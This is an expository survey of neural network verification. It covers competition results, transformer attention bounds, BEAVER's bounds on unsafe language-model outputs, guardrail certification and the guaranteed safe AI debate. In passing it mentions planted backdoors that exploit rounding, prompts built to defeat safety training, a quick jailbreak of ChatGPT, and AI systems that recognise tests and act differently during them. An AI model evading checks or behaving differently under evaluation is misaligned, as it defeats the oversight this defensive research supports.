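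The rules affect which networks are included. The six-hour limit excludes any network that needs a day per proof, and every tool would score zero on a network too large for one machine. VNN-COMP is a good measure of what verifiers can do in minutes on one GPU, but it doesn't measure how much they could verify with far more time and hardware.

The difficulty of verification can change even when the function stays the same. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more unstable neurons. The two versions behave identically, so an attack could not measure any difference between them. Suppose a neuron's input y always lies between 1 and 3. Its ReLU is stable and outputs y. The expression 2 + ReLU(y − 2) − ReLU(2 − y) also equals y, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN decided 171 of the 220 cases in this benchmark, which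 includes both original and rewritten networks.

### The 2026 results

The 2026 competition, which ended in Lisbon in July, had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the regular track. On CIFAR-100 it decided 160 of 200, up from 129 in 2025, with the same type of machine and the same 100 seconds per case. The benchmark picks its images at random, so the cases may differ between the two years, but a rise of 31 is too large to be due to chance alone. Most of it probably came from better software, so hardware was not the only thing limiting the tool in 2025.

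α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 33 of the CIFAR-100 cases. Four other tools also found 33, including the very basic SuperSimple. These tools use similar attacks, so they could all be missing the same counterexamples. Still, the agreement suggests that the network really is stable in most of the 40 undecided cases, and that the proofs fail because the bounds are too loose for the time available.

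Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It decided 3,108 cases in the regular track, 98% of the winner's total. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it, compared with one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT (a count that includes missing counterexamples).

AI has evidently made competitive verifiers much easier to write. But Vibecheck had difficulty with much the same problems as α,β-CROWN. It decided 158 of the CIFAR-100 cases, two fewer than the winner. Both tools combine tuned slopes with branch and bound on a GPU, so their shared method is more likely to be the obstacle than the quality of either program.

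A new benchmark uses networks that their developers trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out without an answer, and those used about 35 days of machine time.

The timeouts can hide which network is better. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255 under ℓ∞, Kaulen compared a seven-layer network with a wider version:

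| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

These figures don't show whether widening the network made it more fragile or only harder to verify, because some cases timed out. If the property holds in all of those cases, the wider network's robust accuracy is 74.61%, against 72.62% for the standard one. If it fails in all of them, the standard network is ahead by almost six points.

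The competition used 60 of these cases, chosen to include many slow ones. α,β-CROWN had decided 42 of them in Kaulen's runs, and it decided 38 in the competition, where the average time limit was six minutes, almost two thirds shorter. This comparison is rough because the machine and settings may have differed. But if time were the main obstacle, the shorter limit should have reduced the total by more than four, given how many of the cases were slow.

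### Spreading one proof over two processors

More hardware can also provide more memory. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods used to train large models so that the software underlying α,β-CROWN could spread one network across two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the matrices of linear bounds. It halved peak memory for one very wide layer. In deeper networks, however, it falls back on interval bounds at some intermediate neurons, which can leave the final bounds sound but far too loose to be useful.

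Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the weights, so each GPU permanently stores half of every weight matrix. When the calculation reaches a layer, the GPUs exchange their halves, briefly hold the full matrix, and then free the space. Both perform the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, and the resulting bounds were identical to the last bit. For networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer, peak memory fell by 34 to 39%. With eight layers of 4,096 neurons, it fell from 16.7 to 10.2 gigabytes on each GPU.

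These savings apply to plain CROWN and almost vanish once the tool tunes slopes and splits neurons, because it then needs separate slopes for each neuron in each piece of the search. In a digit-reading network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two GPUs slightly increased peak memory on each, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes, because communication needed extra space. The larger CIFAR-100 network had 95 megabytes of weights and more than four gigabytes of slopes, and its peak memory also rose slightly.

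Early runs seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for the two-GPU version. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that this was because the two setups were doing different amounts of work, so in later comparisons they made both setups process the same pieces.

The experiments support only a narrow version of the claim that limited compute keeps provable guarantees from reaching deployed models. A very wide network may not fit on one GPU, and sharding it across several can make a first attempt at verification possible. But the study doesn't report any competition case that could be decided with two GPUs and not with one. On the larger CIFAR-100 network, one GPU was enough to prove the same property without any splitting.

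Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest sharding the slopes next, and dividing the pieces of the search among GPUs to save time. Dividing the search would let two GPUs process up to twice as many pieces per second as one, but in the worst case that allows only one more split. Better cuts and better choices of which neuron to split can save far more time than a second GPU.

### When a proof and a counterexample disagree

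Szász and colleagues used planted backdoors to exploit the mismatch between exact proofs and rounded arithmetic. This mismatch can also affect ordinary networks when two scores are very close.

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so neighbouring values near 100 are about 0.000008 apart. If the correct label's exact score is near 100 and beats its rival's by 0.000001, a proof that the correct label wins is valid, but the running network may compute a tie or give the rival the higher score. The result can vary between machines because a GPU and a CPU may add the same numbers in different orders.

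The verifier's own calculations have the same problem. If rounding makes a lower limit slightly too high, the limit is no longer sound. A tool can avoid this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, but this takes extra work. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and the higher precision reduces rounding errors but does not eliminate them.

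In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a specification on the machine where they were discovered but not on the machine used to check them. They had not seen this in earlier years, so they scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 0.000001.

The choice of rule made a large difference on CIFAR-100. Under the exact rule, the tool NNV came first with 190 proofs. That rule also credited α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples on the same 200 cases, so it must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least 19 cases. With the small tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties and its score fell to zero. Rounding may not fully explain the contradictions, since NNV also has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

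SoundnessBench exposed more false proofs. Each of its 50 cases in 2025 contained a planted counterexample that standard attacks have trouble finding. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Both tools earned points for these answers under the exact rule but received penalties for them under the tolerance.

For 2026, the organisers specified the software that replays counterexamples and required the input to meet the specification exactly. If the output then violates the specification with no tolerance, the counterexample counts in full and can overturn another tool's proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise. The rules make verdicts reproducible,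 but the reference software also rounds, so a borderline case could still get a different verdict on another system.

A proof about a deployed classifier would have to allow for rounding error. If the proved margin is larger than the total rounding error on the target machine, rounding cannot change the label. Somebody has to bound that error for the particular hardware and software, and repeat the work if either changes.

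Users also have to decide whether to trust the verifier. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an outsider has no comparable way to check a report of "proved". The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. In 2026, a tool could still earn full points for reporting "proved" without supplying a proof.

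## Bounding the computations inside transformers

In most of the competition's networks, a verifier only has to over-estimate ReLUs, which each have one uncertain input. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also multiply uncertain quantities together.

### What attention adds

A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens (pieces of text, or square patches of an image), each of which is a list of numbers. An attention head updates one token with information from the others:

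1. The head computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. All three are weighted sums of the token's own numbers.
2. To score how relevant token B is to token A, the head multiplies A's query by B's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of a token with score s is eˢ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the tokens.
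4. The head's output for A is the average of all the values under these weights.

If the input can vary, the queries, keys, weights and values can too, so steps 2 and 4 both multiply one uncertain number by another. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, another uncertain quantity.

Most verifiers bound each operation separately, which again ignores how quantities that depend on the same input vary together. Suppose an attention head reads two tokens. One has a fixed value and score of 0. The other has a value of 1 − x and a score of 0.405x, where x is between −1 and 1, so its weight rises from 0.4 at x = −1 to 0.6 at x = 1. The head's output is this weight times 1 − x, which reaches its maximum of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 at x = −1. Separate bounds give a limit of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because they combine the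 highest weight with the highest value even though no single input produces both.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives a more extreme example from layer normalisation. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, each token is represented by 768 numbers. If a token can change by any amount up to a given Euclidean length, the squares of the 768 changes add up to at most the square of that length. But any single number could account for the whole change, so a method that bounds each square separately must allow for every square reaching that maximum at once. Once the mean is subtracted, the method's bound on the squared changes' contribution to the variance is 767 times too large.

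### The vision transformer benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark in the 2025 competition, kept the networks shallow and narrow because vision transformers are so hard to verify. Kaulen and colleagues list two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and cuts each CIFAR-10 image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches.

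The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which rescales numbers using averages stored during training. These averages are constant during verification, so the step is linear and bounding it loses no precision.

The networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unperturbed images correctly. The specification lets every pixel value change by up to 1/255, which is one step in an 8-bit image. The team removed images for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts or a basic CROWN-like method found a proof. It then picked 100 of the remaining images for each network and allowed 100 seconds per image. When a verifier fails on one of these images, loose bounds are the likely reason, because a strong attack found no counterexample.

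### Tighter bounds on products

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to transformers in 2020, and Gregory Bonaert and colleagues followed in 2021 with a method meant to be faster and more precise. Shi's team bounded each product of a query entry q and a key entry k with a flat plane. If q is at least q_L and k is at least k_L, then (q − q_L)(k − k_L) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a lower bound that is linear in q and k:

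qk ≥ k_L q + q_L k − q_L k_L

The same reasoning from the upper limits q_U and k_U gives another plane:

qk ≥ k_U q + q_U k − q_U k_U

Shi's method always uses the plane from the lower limits. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both planes. At any point, the larger of the two is the tighter bound, but their maximum is not a linear function. They rewrite the maximum as the first plane plus ReLU(second plane − first plane), which lets them apply existing methods for ReLUs. As in α-CROWN, they then replace the ReLU with a line whose slope α is adjustable between 0 and 1. This gives a weighted average of the two planes, with weight α on the second.

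If q and k both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, their product is x², which is never negative. The planes that bound it from below are −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, and each can fall to −3. An equal blend of the two is −1 everywhere, so tuning the blend raises the lower limit from −3 to −1. No blend can reach the true minimum of 0, because both planes equal −1 at x = 0.

Liu and colleagues tested this on networks with up to six layers that judge whether a review is positive or negative, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each specification let the numbers that represent one word change by a limited total amount, called the radius. The new method did little better than Shi's with one layer, but with six layers the largest radius it could certify was up to 3.6 times as large as Shi's.

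On one of the two review datasets, the tuning raised the average time to find the largest certifiable radius for the six-layer network from 11 seconds to 16 minutes on two GPUs. A faster version, which picks one of the two planes by a simple rule, took 13 seconds and enlarged the radius by up to 1.8 times. The six-layer networks use a simplified normalisation that leaves out the variance, so they avoid the problem that Ataei describes.

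In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also blend existing planes and derive a second family of adjustable bounds from tangents to quadratic curves. Both methods verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and their bounds were tighter by a margin that grew with the depth of the network.

A larger radius does not necessarily cover more sentences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around the numbers that represent a word may contain few other meaningful words. A proof over that region may therefore not cover replacing the word with a synonym, one of the attacks that motivated the work.

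### The exact optimum for softmax

When a verifier reaches the softmax, it often has only an interval for each score and, for each token, a fixed coefficient that is a lower limit on what the token's value contributes to the margin. It must then find the lowest possible weighted average of these coefficients. Earlier methods over-estimated the softmax first and applied the coefficients afterwards. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves the combined problem exactly.

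Raising a token's score moves the average towards that token's coefficient. The average is therefore lowest when tokens with coefficients below it have their highest possible scores and tokens with coefficients above it have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by coefficient, the method only has to find the cut-off between these two groups. With K tokens there are K + 1 possible cut-offs, compared with 2ᴷ ways of setting every score to one end of its interval.

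For example, take three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 5, and let the exponential of each score lie between 1 and 2.

| Tokens at their highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 |
| The first | (0 + 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.5 |
| The first two | (0 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 1.4 |
| All three | (0 + 2 + 10) / 6 = 2 |

The exact minimum is 1.4. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a higher lower bound from the intervals alone, because any combination of scores inside them might occur, including the one that produces 1.4.

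The earlier two-token head has a maximum output of 0.8. If its weight and value depended on two unrelated numbers, its output could reach 1.2. The intervals are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only intervals must return an upper bound of at least 1.2 for both. Ataei uses a similar pair of examples to show that a more accurate method must link the scores to the values.

Solving the softmax exactly still helps a great deal on small networks. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained networks with a single attention layer to tell handwritten zeros from ones, cutting each image into 16 patches. At ε = 0.03 under ℓ∞, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images, and a version with the exact softmax step certified 77.8%. Certification was much harder with all ten digits, where the share rose from 3.3% to 12.9% with ε reduced to 0.02.

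They also tested a full transformer block, in which ordinary layers follow the attention, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The network classified 70.8% of unperturbed images correctly. At ε = 0.02, certified accuracy was 5.6% with CROWN and rose to 14.0% when they took the better of the two bounds for each rival label.

The softmax step takes almost no time. On a similar block for handwritten digits, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone, and the sorting took about 0.02% of the total. Nearly all the extra time went into computing the intervals and coefficients, which also cause most of the remaining looseness in the bounds. In a tiny test case with one row of attention, the bounds on the values accounted for 0.157 of a total gap of 0.205. None of the trained networks had more than one block.

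### Conic certificates for GPT-2's attention heads

Ataei's method bounds a whole attention head at once, which keeps the link between scores and values. It treats every product as a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. For a single number x, with X standing for its square, the condition is X ≥ x². This gives the exact lower limit of 0 in the example where blended planes could only reach −1.

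For an attention head, the matrix includes the products of the attention weights and the token changes, so a high weight and a high value can no longer be chosen independently. The softmax needs separate constraints. An exponential cone represents the lower side of the exponential exactly, and a straight line bounds the upper side.

Ataei proves that the error of this certificate shrinks at least as fast as the square of the perturbation. Halving a small perturbation roughly halves how far the output can move but cuts the error bound to about a quarter. In examples like the two-token head, an interval method's error only halves, so it stays the same fraction of the output's range however small the perturbation is.

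The proofs also show that the problem is hard because the query and keys can vary together, not because of softmax. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case efficiently, taking a median of 0.13 seconds for a GPT-2 head. If the query and keys can vary together, with a separate interval for each number in them, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within 1/200 of the output's range once the score between the two tokens can vary by 1.12 to 2. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out good bounds on a particular trained head.

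The experiments cover all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but only one head at a time. Ataei counts results in units, each a combination of one head, one prompt, one position in the text and one perturbation radius. The specification concerns how far the head's output can move along its original direction when all the tokens it reads can change. The table shows each method's median overestimate of that distance, as a share of the output's range of movement. Each row covers 720 units (144 heads on five prompts), with each head reading five tokens.

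| Largest change, relative to each token's length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 19% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter in every unit. Ataei repeated the comparison with the query fixed, where the exact worst case is available, and the certificate was again tighter every time. In these tests, a search for the worst input nearly matched the exact answer, so the gap between proof and attack came from loose bounds. Giving α-CROWN more computation did not help. Its median gap, relative to the certificate's, changed by less than 0.1% between 20 and 500 rounds of tuning.

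Computing the certificate took a median of 10 seconds per unit with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one, on a 16-core workstation without a GPU. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. The certificate's computing time also rises quickly with the length of the text. With a varying query, the median was 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 seconds for 13. Ataei describes a sparser version whose size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but did not measure how much accuracy it loses.

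Certifying all 144 heads on one five-token passage at one radius would take almost an hour at 22 seconds per head. This would produce a separate certificate for each head but no guarantee about the text GPT-2 generates. The certificates also do not cover layer normalisation, because the perturbations apply to each head's input after that step.

### Where the looseness comes from

In a further experiment, Ataei measured how much looseness comes from treating operations separately in a larger part of GPT-2. A block contains layer normalisation and ordinary layers as well as attention heads. Ataei changed one token at the input of a block and measured the effect on a head in the next block, using 132 units from four pairs of neighbouring blocks. Ataei subtracted the block's linear response to the change and bounded only the remainder, which linear bounds cannot represent exactly.

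The sum of the separate operations' worst cases was 33 to 722 times the true maximum, with a median of 140. At the two smaller radii, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times this sum, with a median of 1.63. Nearly all of CROWN's looseness therefore came from treating the operations separately.

A factor of about 11 in the looseness arises because the operations do not all reach their worst cases at the same input. The remaining factor of about 14 arises because the bound does not let opposing effects cancel, and because it treats the two quantities in a product as if they peaked together. The non-linear function in the ordinary layers and the products of attention weights and values contributed between 79% and 92% of the sum, so better softmax bounds would leave most of the looseness in place.

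CROWN's 140-fold over-estimate applies only to the curved part of a block's response, because the test removed the linear part. The linear part is usually larger when the perturbation is small, so CROWN over-estimates the block's whole effect by a smaller factor. But the curved part grows with the square of the perturbation, and any proof about several blocks has to bound it. Ataei's certificates work only within a single attention head and have not yet been extended to all the operations in a block.

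## Properties proved about language model output

Even tight bounds on every attention head would not show what text a model can write. Properties of text are also hard to specify. As Liu and colleagues acknowledged, the region around a word's embedding may contain few other meaningful words, and the outputs that people most want to rule out, such as harmful advice, have no agreed definition.

### Too many strings to check

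The most direct specification would be that no prompt of up to n tokens leads to a bad response. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can check this by running the model. If a verifier can only feed in strings and look at the results, it can't soundly answer "proved" after skipping a string, because another model could behave identically on every string it tried and badly on the one it skipped. In the worst case, the verifier therefore has to try every string. A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vⁿ strings of length n, so with 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of length ten.

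This argument applies only to verifiers that treat the model as a black box. If a set of inputs has a compact description, a verifier that uses the model's weights can check the whole set at once, as CROWN does for images.

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states in which each token moves the machine between states and carries a weight. A string's weight is calculated by multiplying the weights along each of its paths through the states and adding the results. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such machines and checking their properties.

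The translation covers a transformer with a single attention layer. A program can update attention's weighted average one token at a time if it also stores the total weight so far. The published formula divides by the total weight twice, an error that is easy to correct. The method tabulates the output for every prefix followed by every suffix, up to a chosen length. If scaling and adding r rows of this table can produce all the others, an automaton with r states reproduces the model exactly up to that length. If not, the automaton only approximates the model.

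The table has the same counting problem, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the prefixes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prefixes of at most two tokens, it has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer for this reason.

### Bounding the responses to one prompt

Fixing the prompt makes the count more manageable. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that computes guaranteed bounds on P, the total probability of the responses that meet a requirement.

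A separate program, called the oracle, decides whether a finished response meets the requirement. It can be anything from a text search to another neural network, as long as it always gives the same verdict on the same response. BEAVER builds a tree of responses, starting from the empty one, and repeats two steps:

1. It picks the most probable response, finished or not, that it has not yet dealt with.
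2. If the response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once (a forward pass) to get the probability of every next token, and adds all the extended responses to the tree. If the response is finished, the oracle gives its verdict.

The lower limit on P is the total probability of the responses that passed. The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed. Both limits hold at every stage, so a user can stop the program at any time. Otherwise it stops when no unresolved response has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε.

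For example, suppose a model has three tokens, A, B and X, and its responses are always two tokens long. The requirement is that X never appears, and ε is 0.05. The first token is A with probability 0.6, B with 0.35 and X with 0.05. After A, the probabilities of A, B and X are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After B, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Action | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the empty response: A 0.6, B 0.35, X 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
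| Expand A: AA 0.30, AB 0.18, AX 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
| Expand B: BA 0.21, BB 0.07, BX 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| AA, BA and AB pass | 0.69 | 1 |
| AX fails | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| BB passes, BX fails | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Only responses that start with X are now unresolved. Their total probability is 0.05, so BEAVER stops after three forward passes. All of them break the rule, so P is exactly 0.76, but the oracle in this example cannot establish that because it only checks finished responses. The real program can also check unfinished responses when later tokens cannot undo a violation, so it would find the exact value here.

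Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that starts from an empty tree and expands one response per pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer forward passes than BEAVER. Every such method must expand all the unfinished responses with a probability above ε, because leaving any of them unresolved would exceed the tolerance. BEAVER expands only these. It can reach each one without expanding less probable responses, because a response is never more probable than its beginning.

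The theorem concerns the tolerance. A small tolerance does not guarantee a narrow interval, because thousands of responses that each have a probability below ε can add up to a large total.

### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to five models with downloadable weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16. They set three requirements:

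- **Privacy:** the response contains none of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron.
- **Code:** the model's completion of a C or C++ program matches no rule in a detector of insecure code.
- **Toxicity:** a classifier called Detoxify gives the response a toxicity score below 0.5.

Responses could be up to 16 tokens long for privacy and 32 for the other two. The researchers labelled a prompt "safe" if they could prove P is at least 0.9, and "risky" if they could prove it is lower. "Safe" is a weak label, since up to one response in ten may still be toxic. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts out of 300.

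| Model | Toxicity | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, or two GPUs for the largest model. With 32 prompts running at once, a full set of 300 took under 25 minutes.

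On the code task, 40% to 54% of the prompts stayed undecided. At most 49 of the 300 used up their budget of 2,500 forward passes, so most of the undecided prompts had reached the tolerance of 0.001 and still had too much probability left in unlikely responses. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, every prompt reached the tolerance, but the limits on P still averaged 0.03 and 0.32. Unlike the looseness of CROWN, this gap comes entirely from responses that BEAVER has not examined, because BEAVER runs the network itself and does not over-estimate what it computes.

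A larger model needs more compute for each forward pass, but not necessarily more passes. The number of passes depends on how many likely beginnings a response has, and this grows quickly with the response's length. A 32-token response is only a sentence or two, and Wadhwa and colleagues name longer responses as the next obstacle.

The BEAVER paper also compares its method with a sampler that draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones in the same way. Across the five models, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampler did on the toxicity task, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On the code task, it proved 1.2 times as many.

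This comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because a repeated response adds nothing to a proof. A statistical answer needs far fewer samples. If 30% of a model's responses are acceptable, 20 samples will almost certainly show that the share is below 90%. That takes at most 640 forward passes, compared with BEAVER's average of 595 for Gemma-3-12B. In such cases, BEAVER's main advantage is certainty. BEAVER cannot show that a bad response is impossible, because it leaves the rarest responses unexamined.

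Each proof covers one exact prompt, so adding even a comma would require a new proof. Each proof also assumes that the model samples from its unaltered probabilities (a temperature of 1) and that the response ends at the length limit. The 300 prompts for each task are very unlike everyday prompts because they combine a few dozen basic requests with system prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

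Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER on two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled reasoning whose draft code passed the insecure-code detector, then bounded the probability that the final answer would pass too. They proved the answer risky for 22% of these samples from one model and 49% from the other, a risk that checking only the draft would have missed.

### Guarantees over many prompts

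Extending these results to unchecked prompts requires statistics. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from all combinations of request and system prompt, so they could use the sample to estimate a minimum share of risky prompts in the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and 27% of the code prompts are risky for each of the five models. These figures apply only to the collection that the researchers built themselves.

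*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a way of generating text. A guardrail model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, checks the response at the end of each claim (roughly a sentence). If it flags a claim, the program deletes that claim and the language model tries again. After too many failures, the program adds random noise to the language model's stored calculations to make its attempts more varied.

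The resulting guarantee is statistical. The researchers run the system on a set of calibration prompts, record the guardrail's risk scores (from 0 to 1), and calculate an upper limit on the risk that holds with a chosen confidence. If 100 calibration responses all scored zero, the formula would put the risk below about 3% with 95% confidence. The theorem is worded as a limit on the risk of a new response, but the inequalities in its proof limit the average over prompts. That average can be low even if a few prompts nearly always produce unsafe text. The calculation also assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and an attacker with a new kind of jailbreak would violate that assumption.

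Tests on two Llama-3.1 models used prompts that included text optimised to defeat the models' safety training. The measured risk stayed below the target of 0.10 in every certified configuration. Generation took about seven seconds per prompt, or less than five with caching. Picking the best of ten complete responses took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

Kang and colleagues also state that, without the random disturbances, their procedure samples correctly from the responses the guardrail would approve. This cannot be true in general. Suppose a response opens with sentence A or B with equal probability, and the guardrail approves every continuation of B but only a tenth of the continuations of A. About 9% of the approved responses then open with A. If a program keeps the first sentence and retries only the second, half of its responses will still open with A. The error affects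 what the system writes, but the limit on risk does not depend on the claim.

The greater weakness is that risk is defined by the guardrail's output, so a harmful response the guardrail misses counts as safe in both the calibration data and the guarantee.

### Proofs about the classifiers that screen text

Verifying the screening classifier looks more promising, because it is smaller than the model it protects and has only a few possible outputs. The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition takes this approach. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons uses them to classify the sentence. One version detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries.

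According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's developers produced its specifications by first rewriting each sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning. They changed characters and words, and asked a language model for paraphrases. They then converted each version into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same correct label. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 cases in 2025.

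These proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpretation of the sentence. A paraphrase the developers did not anticipate may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, studied classifiers with up to eight billion parameters by verifying only their last step. They trained three guardrails, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text. Each one reduces a prompt to a single list of numbers, then turns a weighted sum of them into a score between 0 and 1. Interval bound propagation computes the lowest score in a box, which is defined by a range for each number in the list. Because only one layer is verified, the result is exact and takes almost no computation.

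The researchers drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 prompts known to be harmful. For all three classifiers, the proof failed whether they used one large box or several small ones. This tells us little new, because running the classifier on the prompts was enough to show that it missed some of them. Some scored 0.07 or lower, well below every threshold in the study, and a proof covering all the prompts must fail if the classifier misses even one.

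A successful proof would not have covered much either, since only 23% of new harmful prompts fell inside the large box in a test with the Llama classifier. Nobody can turn a failing point in the box back into text, so a failed proof does not give developers a prompt to study.

Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same data. They calculated the probability that a point drawn from such a distribution scores above the classifier's threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With a lower threshold, BERT reached 100%, but it then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts. The percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but nothing guarantees that real harmful prompts follow them. The Llama classifier, for example, had caught all 100 harmful prompts in an ordinary test, compared with the calculated 80%.

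### Specifications about effects on the world

A text classifier can only judge words, and the harm that a response does usually depends on what happens next. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose specifying those effects directly. A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
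- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces evidence that others can check that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The car-following benchmark described earlier is a small example. The equations of motion are the world model, the safe distance is the specification, and CORA is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same structure for far more capable systems. The guarantee could be a proof for all inputs or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They argue that the public should ideally help decide how much risk is acceptable.

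Their case rests largely on the limits of testing. They write that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Testing also relies on the assumption that later inputs will resemble the test inputs. This assumption fails if a system can recognise a test and behave differently during it, or if the system changes the world in which it operates. The researchers compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

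Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can write the required world model, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are very hard to get. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says one group of proposals would need the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of around 40% of human RNA is still unknown.

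Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. A world model does not have to be exact if it cautiously includes every outcome that might occur. A verifier can also use several models, or several definitions of harm, when nobody knows which is right. This is a good answer for a system with a narrow task, but a cautious model for a general-purpose assistant would have to allow for so many possible consequences that the verifier could prove very few actions safe. Loose interval bounds cause a similar problem.

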